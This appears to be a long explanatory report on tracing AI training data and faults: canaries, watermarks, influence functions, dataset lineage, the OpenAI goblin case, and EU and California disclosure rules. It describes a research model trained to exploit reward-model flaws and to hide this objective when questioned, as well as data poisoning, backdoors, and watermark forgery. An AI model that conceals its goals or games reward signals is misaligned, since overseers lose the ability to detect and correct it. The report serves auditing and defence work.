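The calculation fails if the newspaper chooses its evidence after seeing the results. If it places codes in 50 articles and reports only the best result, the chance that at least one code comes first by luck is about 5 per cent. The newspaper should decide beforehand which tests count, and deposit a hash of the list and the draw with someone independent. The 1 in 1,000 figure is how often an innocent developer's model would fail the test, not the probability that the developer is innocent.

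A canary that ranks low proves little, because the model may have seen it only once and learned almost nothing from it. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding the canary in the page so that human readers won't see or discuss it, but a corpus maker's text-extraction software may then remove it. A positive result doesn't prove that the developer visited the newspaper's own site, because the canary may have entered the training data through a copy on another site. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.892 for less conspicuous canaries, but in simulations, not on real models.

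### Watermarks that pass to a student

AI companies can mark their models' output in a similar way. In a common kind of text watermark, a secret key makes a new split of the possible next tokens at each position, into a "green" half and a "red" half. The model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice this, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) cites an August 2026 post in which Anthropic described a watermark for Claude's text.

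A student model trained on watermarked text learns some of the watermark's preferences for certain tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) named this effect and showed that it can reveal distillation with high confidence, whereas unmarked text is hard to trace in realistic conditions. To test a student, the watermark's owner gives it the beginnings of many texts and records its most likely next token for each. In 1,000 such predictions, an unrelated model should choose about 500 green tokens, the ones the watermark favors. A count of 560 or more would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

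*TextSeal* (2026) tested whether watermarks in a teacher model's solutions can be detected in a student trained on them, using a 14-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter student and 5,000 maths problems. All three watermarks in the study left a clear trace in the student, which learned as much maths as it did from unmarked solutions. In *Radioactive Feedback*, a watermark passed to the student even though the teacher wrote none of the training answers and only scored the student's own.

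Filtering has little effect on a watermark, because each record carries a small part of it in ordinary words. Removing half of the records leaves the pattern in the other half, and Zhang and colleagues say that a trace can be detectable when only 5 per cent of the training text is watermarked. Rewriting is much more effective because it replaces the word choices that form the pattern, and *DITTO* (2025) reports earlier findings that this can largely erase the trace. The rewriting that preserved most of the planted claims in Graf and colleagues' experiment could therefore remove a watermark, even if the developer only meant to tidy up its web text. Further training is less of a threat. The mark in *Radioactive Feedback* was still detectable afterwards, though targeted removal weakened it more.

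A trace shows that a model learned from watermarked text, but not how that text got into its training data. A developer might have bought answers from a vendor whose contractors had pasted them from the watermarked chatbot. Someone may also have forged the watermark. *DITTO* trains a student model on a company's watermarked output, extracts the pattern it learned, and adds that pattern to another model's text, which then appears to come from the company.

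### Evidence for an investigator and for a court

An investigator can follow up a weak signal because a false lead wastes only time, but a court needs to know how often the method is wrong, and the opposing side has every reason to attack it. Of the tests that don't need the developer's help, Zhang and colleagues accept three as sound: random canaries, watermarks and the extraction of long passages.

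| Method | Access needed | What a good result supports | Whom it should convince |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of training data | Data, code, checkpoints and similar hardware | The declared data accounts for most of the training | An auditor, and a court if the dispute concerns large amounts of data |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof and the commitments | The committed data went through the stated steps | A court, for exactly that claim |
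| Secure hardware | A signed attestation | A particular program ran, on particular data if it recorded the hash | A court that trusts the chip's maker |
| Membership inference | Token probabilities, ideally with a close reference model | The model probably saw the document or something like it | An investigator |
| Dataset inference | The same, plus comparable unused documents | The model probably trained on the collection | An investigator, or a court if a random draw decided which documents stayed unpublished |
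| Random canary | Token probabilities and a dated record of the draw | The marked text was in the training data | A court |
| Watermark trace | The key and the student's predictions or output | The student learned from marked text | A court, if forgery is unlikely |
| Long verbatim extract | Ordinary use of the model | The passage, or a copy of it, was in the training data | A court |

The last method is the easiest to explain to a judge. If a short prompt makes a model reproduce several unusual sentences word for word, coincidence is an implausible explanation. But most training data never comes out this way. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 items their test had correctly identified, and even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

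A developer who expects a lawsuit can also rewrite protected texts before training on them. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) argues that evidence for a court has to remain reliable after such rewriting, because the judge can't see the original training data. Membership inference depends mostly on exact wording, so it is poorly suited to providing that evidence. Rewriting can also remove a canary or a watermark, which leaves the owner of the text with no evidence. Only a check of the developer's own files would show what went into the rewriting program.

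## Can a fault in a model be traced back to its source?

A developer that has kept its own files can trace a fault in its model back to its cause. OpenAI did this in 2026 to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins, which was a harmless fault.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the company's investigation of GPT-5.1's verbal habits, which began after the model's launch in November 2025, when users complained that it was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

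Goblin mentions rose more with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose for the model, had a system prompt that called for playful language. It accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, which made mentions about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. If the increase had come from a trend in internet text, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

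The prompt explained some of the playfulness, but not why the goblins increased from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the scoring used in reinforcement learning, so it used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

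But goblins also appeared in conversations without the Nerdy prompt, where that reward had never applied. OpenAI tracked the mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, so the habit was spreading beyond the setting that had rewarded it. Fine-tuning could then reinforce the habit, because OpenAI had used text written by its models as fine-tuning data. A search of GPT-5.5's data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and frogs, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

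OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. This came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt to keep them out. This suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it from the model, so users who want the goblins back can delete the instruction with a command that OpenAI published.

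The explanation is convincing, but OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappear, which would confirm it. The fault was also easier to trace because it was a rare word that anyone could count, and because the investigators had the models' outputs, the scores and the fine-tuning data. A company that had trained its own model on ChatGPT's answers might have picked up goblins too, but it couldn't have traced them to a reward signal inside OpenAI.

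### Searching the training text

When a model produces an odd phrase, a developer can search the training data for it. Reading trillions of tokens for each search would take too long, so a search engine called infini-gram builds a sorted index in advance. It treats every position in the corpus as the start of a passage and lists the positions in alphabetical order of their passages, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to one another, like words with the same beginning in a dictionary. The program finds them by repeatedly halving the list, and 43 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion positions.

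*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses infini-gram to connect the answers of the Allen Institute's open OLMo models with their full training data. For each token in an answer, the program looks up the text from that token onwards in a sorted index of the training data. The whole text is usually not there, but the longest match is in one of the entries on either side of where it would be, so a single look-up finds it. The program discards any match that lies inside a longer one and keeps those with the least common combinations of words, about 23 for an average answer of 458 tokens. It fetches up to ten documents for each match. The search covers 3.2 billion documents and took 4.46 seconds on average.

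In one test, an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from a mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found a line of the model's calculation word for word in data from the later stages of training. That doesn't prove the model learned the calculation there. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of an answer, or as evidence that the answer is true. A model can assemble a common phrase from many sources, and a document can influence an answer without sharing a phrase with it.

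Exact matching also fails when someone has changed the words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. It did well on passages of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results, because the new names broke each passage into short pieces that many programs share. The same problem arises when a model rewrites text. A search might trace a chatbot's wrong advice on liming soil to the vendor's paragraph, but probably not from there to the forum post.

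### Estimating what an item contributed

Data attribution asks how the model would have behaved without a particular training item. The direct way to find out is to remove the item, retrain the model and compare, which takes a complete training run for every item tested. Influence functions, which researchers borrowed from statistics, estimate the result from the finished model:

influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*).

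Here *z* is the training item, *q* is the answer under investigation, and L is the loss, which is low when the model assigns a text a high probability. The gradient ∇L(*z*) lists how much the loss on *z* would change if each weight rose slightly. The Hessian, H, describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. With *n* training items, H⁻¹∇L(*z*)/*n* estimates how the weights would change if the developer retrained without *z*. Multiplying this by ∇L(*q*) estimates the resulting change in the loss on the answer. A high score means the answer would become less likely without *z*.

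Suppose a model has a single weight, which is its prediction for every measurement in a list, and its loss on a measurement is half the squared error. After training on 2, 4, 6 and 8, its weight is their average, 5. H is 1 and the gradient for the last measurement is 5 − 8 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing the 8 would change the weight by −3/4, to 4.25. Retraining on 2, 4 and 6 gives 4. With a thousand measurements, the formula's error would be only 0.1% of the change in the weight.

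Language models don't meet the assumptions behind this calculation. The formula requires training to have reached a point where any change to the weights would increase the loss. Developers usually stop earlier, and some changes to a large model's weights would leave the loss the same or reduce it. Mathematicians can adjust H so that the calculation still gives an answer, but this changes what the answer means. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) interprets it as the model's response to giving an item more weight, not as a direct prediction of retraining without the item.

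The computation and storage required are another obstacle. A small model with 124 million weights has a Hessian with about 15 quadrillion entries, so every practical method approximates it. Many also compress each training example's gradient and store it for later searches. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a more compact way to store the gradients and compares it with other methods on a model of that size.

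They judged each method by the linear datamodelling score, a test that *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) also describes. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data, then check how well the influence estimates predicted the order of the results. A score of 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. The new method scored 0.34 with 511 gibibytes of stored gradients, and answered 487 queries in under five minutes. An older method, EK-FAC, scored 0.39 but took 20 hours because it recalculated the gradients each time.

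*LoRIF* also tested the original question directly by removing 50 items, one at a time, from a set of 1,024, retraining the model after each removal, and repeating the comparison with 50 random starting points. The correlation between the estimated and measured effects was about 0.40. An investigator could use a ranking by estimated effect to decide what to read first, but not to prove that a particular item caused a fault.

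The largest test used a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The stored gradients took up about 1.3 tebibytes, and 1,000 queries took 14 minutes. OLMoTrace searches training data with more than 800 times as many documents. Indexing that data at the same storage per item would take more than a petabyte, and the developer would first have to calculate a gradient for every document.

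### When influence points to the wrong text

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether the highest-scoring items contain what the model needed to learn. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus minus the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact. They looked only at test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences evidently made the difference.

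For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the same pattern. For sentences such as "The boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30 per cent, although an ordinary word search found the right sentences every time. For facts, the best figure was 35 per cent. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, for instance, the highest-ranked sentences might mention only Paris. These figures also depended on comparing a right answer with a wrong one, and someone investigating a real fault may not have both.

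Many of the other sentences were still relevant. A sentence about a boy who hurt his knee can help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". This is useful to a researcher studying how models learn grammar, but a developer looking for something to delete may find the influence spread across thousands of ordinary sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues used small models, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and trained each version only once.

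Tracing a fact to its source is harder when many training documents repeat it, which is a serious weakness in a search for deliberate poisoning. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up computer function that always returns the same value. Because the facts existed nowhere else, the team knew which documents had taught them. When one document taught each fact, a method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90 per cent of the time. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, TRAK found fewer than 10 per cent of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Adding documents that resembled the test questions but contained no answers reduced TRAK's success almost to zero.

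Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to two ordinary choices in the calculation. Attribution methods usually average over a whole document, but only a few tokens in it may state the fact. The usual loss also gives little weight to tokens that the finished model predicts confidently, so the tokens that state a fact count less the better the model has learned it. The gradient contains a factor of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability, so a token with a probability of 0.99 counts for a fiftieth as much as one with a probability of 0.5.

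The team removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting, a simple method went from finding 1 per cent of the right documents to all of them. Several methods improved by 35 to 72 percentage points. Removing the factor also helped on another group's benchmark, so the benefit isn't limited to invented facts. Even so, plain word search did well throughout the main test, because each made-up function had a unique name.

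Attribution is unlikely to work as well when the data contains no visible clue, and it has been unreliable at finding the records that carry a hidden preference from a teacher model. Testing the effect of removing a single item can also miss the cause. If a backdoor needs 250 poisoned documents and the attacker has placed 500, removing any one of them changes nothing, even though together they cause the backdoor.

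### Reconstructing a dataset's ancestors

A developer may find the faulty records in a dataset it downloaded and still not know how they got there. Lineage reconstruction works out which older datasets the makers used. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) automated this for fine-tuning datasets with a group of language-model agents. The agents read a dataset's description, research paper, code repository and blog posts, and pick out the datasets its makers used from those they only mentioned. They repeat this for each source until they reach datasets with no known ancestors or ones released before 2020.

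The agents started from 83 popular datasets and found 430 datasets joined by 971 links. General-purpose collections usually drew directly on many sources, while mathematics datasets often had several generations of ancestors. One collection of worked reasoning was nine steps from its most distant ancestor.

The study doesn't report what share of the 971 links is correct. The agents rate their confidence in each link, and people review only those with low ratings, so a mistake with a high rating can get through. If the documentation describes a dataset only as "based on" another, the agent guesses how they are related or records that one contains the other. The method can't find an ancestor that the makers left out of the documentation, by accident or on purpose. *OpenDataArena* (2025), an earlier project from the same laboratory, includes an interactive map of such links with the same limitation.

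Even an incomplete graph can reveal problems that don't appear in any single description. One instruction dataset included an older dataset twice, once directly and once as part of a larger collection, and 46.48 per cent of its records were exact duplicates. The graph also helped explain how test questions were getting into training data. Omni-MATH is a set of difficult mathematics problems used to compare models.

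The dataset Caco-1.3M doesn't list the Omni-MATH test as a source, yet it contains 1,672 of the test's 4,406 problems, or 37.95 per cent. They came from two datasets that Caco's makers had used. One contains 3,502 of the test's problems and the other contains 2,554. In all, Li and colleagues found questions from five tests in 19 datasets. They counted only exact copies, so reworded questions would add to these figures.

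A link in the graph shows which datasets to check, but not how much data they inherited. Of the 799 questions in another test, TheoremQA, 535 were in a dataset called MathInstruct. Only 71 were in OpenThoughts2-1M, which drew on MathInstruct, and 35 were in a later descendant. The team had to compare the records themselves to get these counts. A known batch of bad data could be traced the same way, by using the lineage to list the datasets that could have inherited it and then searching each one for the records. The search would miss a batch that someone had paraphrased along the way.

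### A planted objective

These methods all require the investigator to know what the fault is. Anthropic tested a harder case in 2025 by training a model with a secret objective and asking four teams to find it. The objective, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, involved reward models, which are programs that imitate human ratings during reinforcement learning. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate, and generated documents describing these mistakes as real research findings.

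They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on the documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52 mistakes. It also began to exploit the other five, although it had never been rewarded for doing so. The model had therefore learned a general tendency to produce whatever its training documents described as earning high scores from reward models. The team also trained it not to reveal this tendency when questioned.

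Three of the teams received the training data. About 450 of the 4.5 million items in the main collection, or one in 10,000, were planted documents.

| Team | Access | How it found the planted documents | Total working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Looked up which training texts activated a relevant internal feature of the model | 1.5 hours |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Catalogued odd behaviour, then used internal features | 31 hours |
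| 3 | The same, but without tools for finding internal features | Got the model to mention suspicious terms and was about to search for them when a shared fictional name led to the documents | 10 hours |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find them | More than 70 hours |

Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a single subject each. One researcher on team 1 entered a sentence about an AI model with worrying behaviour, saw which features became active, and read the training texts that activated them most. Some of those texts described the invented mistakes. Team 3 wrote the opening of the model's answer for it, as if the model were making private notes on what not to mention. The model's continuations repeatedly mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team terms to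 search for.

Team 4 identified fewer than 15 per cent of the model's planted behaviours and never found the cause. It came close when it asked the model to rate its own tendency to flatter on a scale of 1 to 10 and got an average of 8.5. But without the training data, the team couldn't rule out the simpler explanation that the developers had trained each odd behaviour directly.

Marks and colleagues caution against treating the game as a fair contest between methods, because the teams differed in size and experience and only one team had no data. The planted documents also stated the secret in plain words, whereas a real objective might come from many small influences that no document describes. This mattered in a later test of keyword searches, where "AI model" led to the planted documents but most searches for combinations of words describing the odd behaviours did not. The data was most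 useful to people who already had some idea of what to search for.

### Removing the cause

Once a developer has found the faulty data, the most reliable remedy is to remove it and retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on it. This takes fairly little compute if the fault entered in fine-tuning, but it may mean repeating almost the whole training run if it entered early in pretraining. The developer also has to find any data that the faulty model generated in the meantime, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

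Even retraining can leave some of the behaviour in place if the list of faulty items is incomplete. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences from Wikipedia that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one half. Their model's accuracy on those facts fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. Some sentences may have escaped the filter because they used other names, and the model could have inferred some answers from related facts. A developer who deletes every obvious statement of a false claim should still test whether the new model repeats it.

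Unlearning is an attempt to remove the effect of unwanted data from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. A common method continues training but reverses the goal for the unwanted items, so that the model gets worse at predicting them while preserving its performance on everything else. Ideally, the result would behave like a model that had never seen the items. Nobody can check this fully without training such a model, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

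The evidence so far on unlearning is discouraging. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2024) found that several unlearning methods failed to eliminate the effects of poisoned data from image and language models, even when given the poisoned items to remove. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) reports that a model made to unlearn a set of facts, then retrained on some of them, recovered 88 per cent of its original accuracy on the others, so the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Unlearning may be good enough to stop a model repeating someone's address in ordinary use, but it is a poor remedy for a suspected backdoor.

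### Recalling a dataset

If the faulty data is in a public dataset, the maker can withdraw it, but other people will already have copies. LAION, the German non-profit behind LAION-5B, took the dataset offline in December 2023 after the Stanford report on child abuse images. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. Child-protection organisations helped it match entries against their lists of hashes and web addresses of known abuse images, so no one at LAION had to look at the pictures. It removed 2,236 of about 5.5 billion links, or about one in 2.5 million.

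LAION asked everyone who held the old list to switch to the new one, and explained how to use the new release to remove the same entries from datasets derived from the old one. It could not make them do so or find out who had. Anyone who had already downloaded the pictures also had copies that changes to the list would not affect.

Withdrawing the list didn't change the models trained on it. The company Runway kept its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on part of LAION-5B, on Hugging Face until late August 2024. Runway described the removal as retiring old models it no longer maintained, not as a recall. By then, other users had uploaded their own copies, and many people had the model on their computers.

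### Training in removable parts

A developer can make removal easier by keeping the effects of different owners' data separate from the start. In July 2025, the Allen Institute and its collaborators published FlexOlmo, which they designed for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. It is a mixture of experts, a model in which some layers have several versions, called experts, and a router selects which of them process each token.

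All the data owners start from the same model, trained on public data. Each owner copies the model's expert layers and trains the copy on its own data, while the public expert and the other shared parts stay fixed. Because every owner trains alongside the same fixed expert, the separately trained experts can be combined afterwards. The router chooses between them by comparing the text with a numerical summary of each owner's documents. The developer can remove an owner's data by deleting that owner's expert and summary, with no further training.

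The FlexOlmo paper tests models with up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks. Adding the owners' experts improved on the public model by an average of 41 per cent, so the model still benefited from the owners' data even though it was kept apart.

FlexOlmo lets a developer delete a data owner's contribution by removing the expert trained on that owner's data. A newspaper that finds one false article in an archive of a million has to retrain its expert without the article or withdraw the whole archive. Removing an expert doesn't fix faults in the public data, because every expert starts from the public model. If another owner has trained an expert on synthetic data written by the combined model, deleting one of the original experts also won't remove what the new expert learned from that data. FlexOlmo doesn't identify which expert caused a fault, so someone still has to trace the fault to its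 source before the developer can delete the right one.

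## What must suppliers disclose by law or by contract?

A developer can trace a fault beyond its own files only if its suppliers kept records and are willing to show them. The European Union and California now require companies that release AI models to publish a description of their training data. Neither requires this of a company merely because it sold some of the data, so a developer that wants a vendor's records has to ask for them in the contract.

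### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of each model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the required form. The rule has covered new models since 2 August 2025, including open models and those that foreign companies offer in the EU. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 and may leave gaps where the information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to find, as long as they explain them.

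The Act's preamble calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The summary is meant mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The Commission also expects it to help researchers and companies that build on the model, but doesn't list protection against tampered data among the summary's aims.

| Type of data | What the provider must state | What it can leave out |
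|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Its own web crawling | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Individual pages, all other domains |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such agreements, and for which media | The rights holders' names |
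| Private data from other companies | General description, and names if already public | The names of most vendors |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which services | How much, and how it chose the records |
| Synthetic data | Names of generators on the market, some information about others | Prompts, settings and filters |
| Other data, including commissioned human work | General description | The names of the companies and workers |

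A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of the same kind, such as text, used to train the model. Fine-tuning sets will rarely reach that threshold. At 500 tokens each, the 2.15 million examples in Olmo 3's fine-tuning mixture would come to about 0.02 per cent of its pretraining data. A provider could therefore describe such sets in general terms, even though a handful of poisoned fine-tuning examples can be enough to bias a model's answers.

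The list of domains covers only sites that the provider crawled itself or paid someone to crawl. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a provider that uses it names the archive and not the sites. A provider whose own crawling took text from 50 million domains would have to name 5 million of them. Small companies name the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission recommends but does not require that providers answer rights holders' questions about unlisted domains.

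The section on synthetic data includes datasets that a vendor generated for the provider. It excludes using a model to clean or enrich existing data, such as by adding descriptions to pictures. It's unclear whether a provider has to report a model that rewrote web pages.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3 per cent of that turnover. The European Commission says the AI Office will check whether providers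 have filled in the form correctly, but not whether particular works were in the training data.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and reports that more than 30 of the companies contacted had neither published a summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

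Suppliers published many more summaries as enforcement approached. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries, including at least one from each of those companies. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but didn't have one, though that count is preliminary because one summary can cover several related models.

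A company that builds a product on someone else's model has a right to more than the public summary. The information that the model's provider owes it, listed in Annex XII of the Act, includes the type and provenance of the training data, although many open models are exempt. If the provider fails to supply this information, the company can complain to the Commission through a dedicated channel, described in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Contractors and staff connected with a model provider can report problems anonymously through a separate channel. The complaint channel covers only the duties of model providers, so a developer can't use it against a data vendor that refuses to answer questions.

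### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians, whether free or paid. Developers had to publish training-data documentation by 1 January 2026, and must do so again before each new release or substantial modification. The law's current text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and those made for national security and available only to federal bodies.

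The law requires a high-level summary of twelve items:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
- the number of data points, which may be a range;
- the types of data points;
- whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent;
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
- whether they contain personal information;
- whether they contain aggregate consumer information;
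- any cleaning or other changes, and the reason for them;
- when the data was collected;
- when the developer first used it;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

As written, California's law requires more disclosure about vendors than the EU template does, because the "sources or owners" of a dataset could include a company that the template lets a provider leave unnamed. The EU template requires more detail about synthetic data. Providers must name the generators they used that are on the market, while California requires developers to say only whether they used synthetic data and lets them add why.

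xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued California in late 2025. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, it argues that the law violates the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law during the case. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not rule that the law was constitutional.

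xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports, and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

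### What published summaries tell a security team

A security team that suspects data tampering wants to know which version of each dataset the developer used, which exact model generated the synthetic data, and who handled the files. The summaries for two leading models contain very little of this information. The right-hand column is based mainly on the assessment in the AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5*.

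| Question | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Which public datasets? | Common Crawl, without a version, and unnamed others | Common Crawl is the only one named |
| Which sites did the company's crawler visit? | Kinds of site only | Not described in enough detail |
| Which models generated synthetic data? | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed internal and third-party models | Not listed |
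| Is it a modified version of an earlier model? | No | "Not applicable" |

Common Crawl publishes a new archive periodically, so people need to know the version to look up which pages a model might have learned from. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found in August that most providers left out the version and that none named the specific websites they crawled, although the template calls for them.

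OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that third parties supplied private data covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". It doesn't name them or give any file hashes. It dates the crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded, but doesn't explain whether someone else collected the older pages or the date means something else.

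The names of the generators are more useful. A reader can learn from them that GPT-5.5, the model that kept mentioning goblins, wrote some of Astra's training data. OpenAI also says that Astra isn't a modification of an earlier model, which makes it less likely that Astra picked up hidden traits by the accidental route that depends on a shared base model. But GPT-5.6 alone comes in at least three versions, called Sol, Terra and Luna, and the summary doesn't specify which of them OpenAI used or with what system prompt. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) has the entry "Not applicable", which also suggests a new model, but it doesn't name the generators, so a reader can't tell which earlier models to test.

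A summary can score well without containing much information. Blankvoort and colleagues scored summaries on up to 242 points, such as whether the provider gave its name and whether a description was clear. The scores measure how well a provider completed the template, which was designed for people with legal rights in the data. Apertus, an open Swiss model, came top with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. Bria 3.2, an image model, scored 95 per cent for usefulness, even though it was trained only on licensed data, about which the template asks very little.

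### What official guidance asks of buyers

Security agencies ask for much more than these laws do, but their guidance is voluntary. In joint guidance from May 2025, the NSA and its partners advised organisations to check outside data before using it, verify hashes, and keep a signed, unalterable record of changes. Dataset makers who distribute links should supply a hash for each item.

The October 2025 guidance from Australia and its partners covers models, software, hardware and services as well as data. Its most practical advice for buyers is to compare checksums and rebuild what they can.

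Both documents assume that the supplier will cooperate. A buyer can't verify a hash that the supplier never published, or rebuild anything without the original components. A buyer who asks for the certificate described in the NSA guidance, which states that a dataset contains no known compromised data, should also ask how the supplier checked.

### Contract terms

Article 25 of the AI Act will require a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, and the companies that supply its tools, services, components or processes. The agreement must set out the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. A data vendor probably counts as such a supplier, although the article doesn't mention datasets. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, so until then developers have to negotiate these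 terms themselves.

Contracts help mainly with paid data, because developers have nobody to negotiate with over most free data. Some dataset makers use the MIT licence, which provides the work "as is", without warranty of any kind. A forum's members have usually never heard of the developer.

A warranty of origin is a promise that the stated source is true, and the buyer can claim compensation if it's false. A vendor who promises that "to its knowledge" agronomists wrote the answers has kept its word even if one of them secretly used a chatbot. Without that qualification, the vendor must compensate the buyer, which gives it a reason to check for chatbot answers. It will probably charge more for taking the risk.

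A breach clause should cover altered data as well as stolen data, and breaches at the vendor's own suppliers. Mercor's public account of its breach left open whether any data had been altered. The period for notifying the buyer should start when the vendor first suspects a problem. If it starts only after the vendor has finished investigating, the buyer could train a model on the affected data in the meantime.

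A buyer of synthetic data needs notice before the vendor changes the generator, its fine-tuning or its system prompt, or lowers the pass mark for records. A vendor that rents its generator can promise to run the same set of test prompts before each batch and report any unexpected difference, because it can't guarantee that the hosting company will never change the model.

Audit rights let the buyer, or someone it appoints, check the vendor's records. The size of the sample determines what an audit can find. Suppose 3,000 of 400,000 examples came from a chatbot. A random sample of 100 has a 53 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 400 has a 95 per cent chance. If instead 250 examples were poisoned, a sample of 400 would have only a 22 per cent chance of including one, and the auditor would still have to recognise it.

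The vendor should also keep the original passages, prompts and rejected records for as long as the buyer uses any model trained on the data, because the buyer may discover a fault months after delivery. An independent third party could hold a copy in case the vendor closes. But stored records can be stolen, and those containing personal data may have to be deleted sooner.

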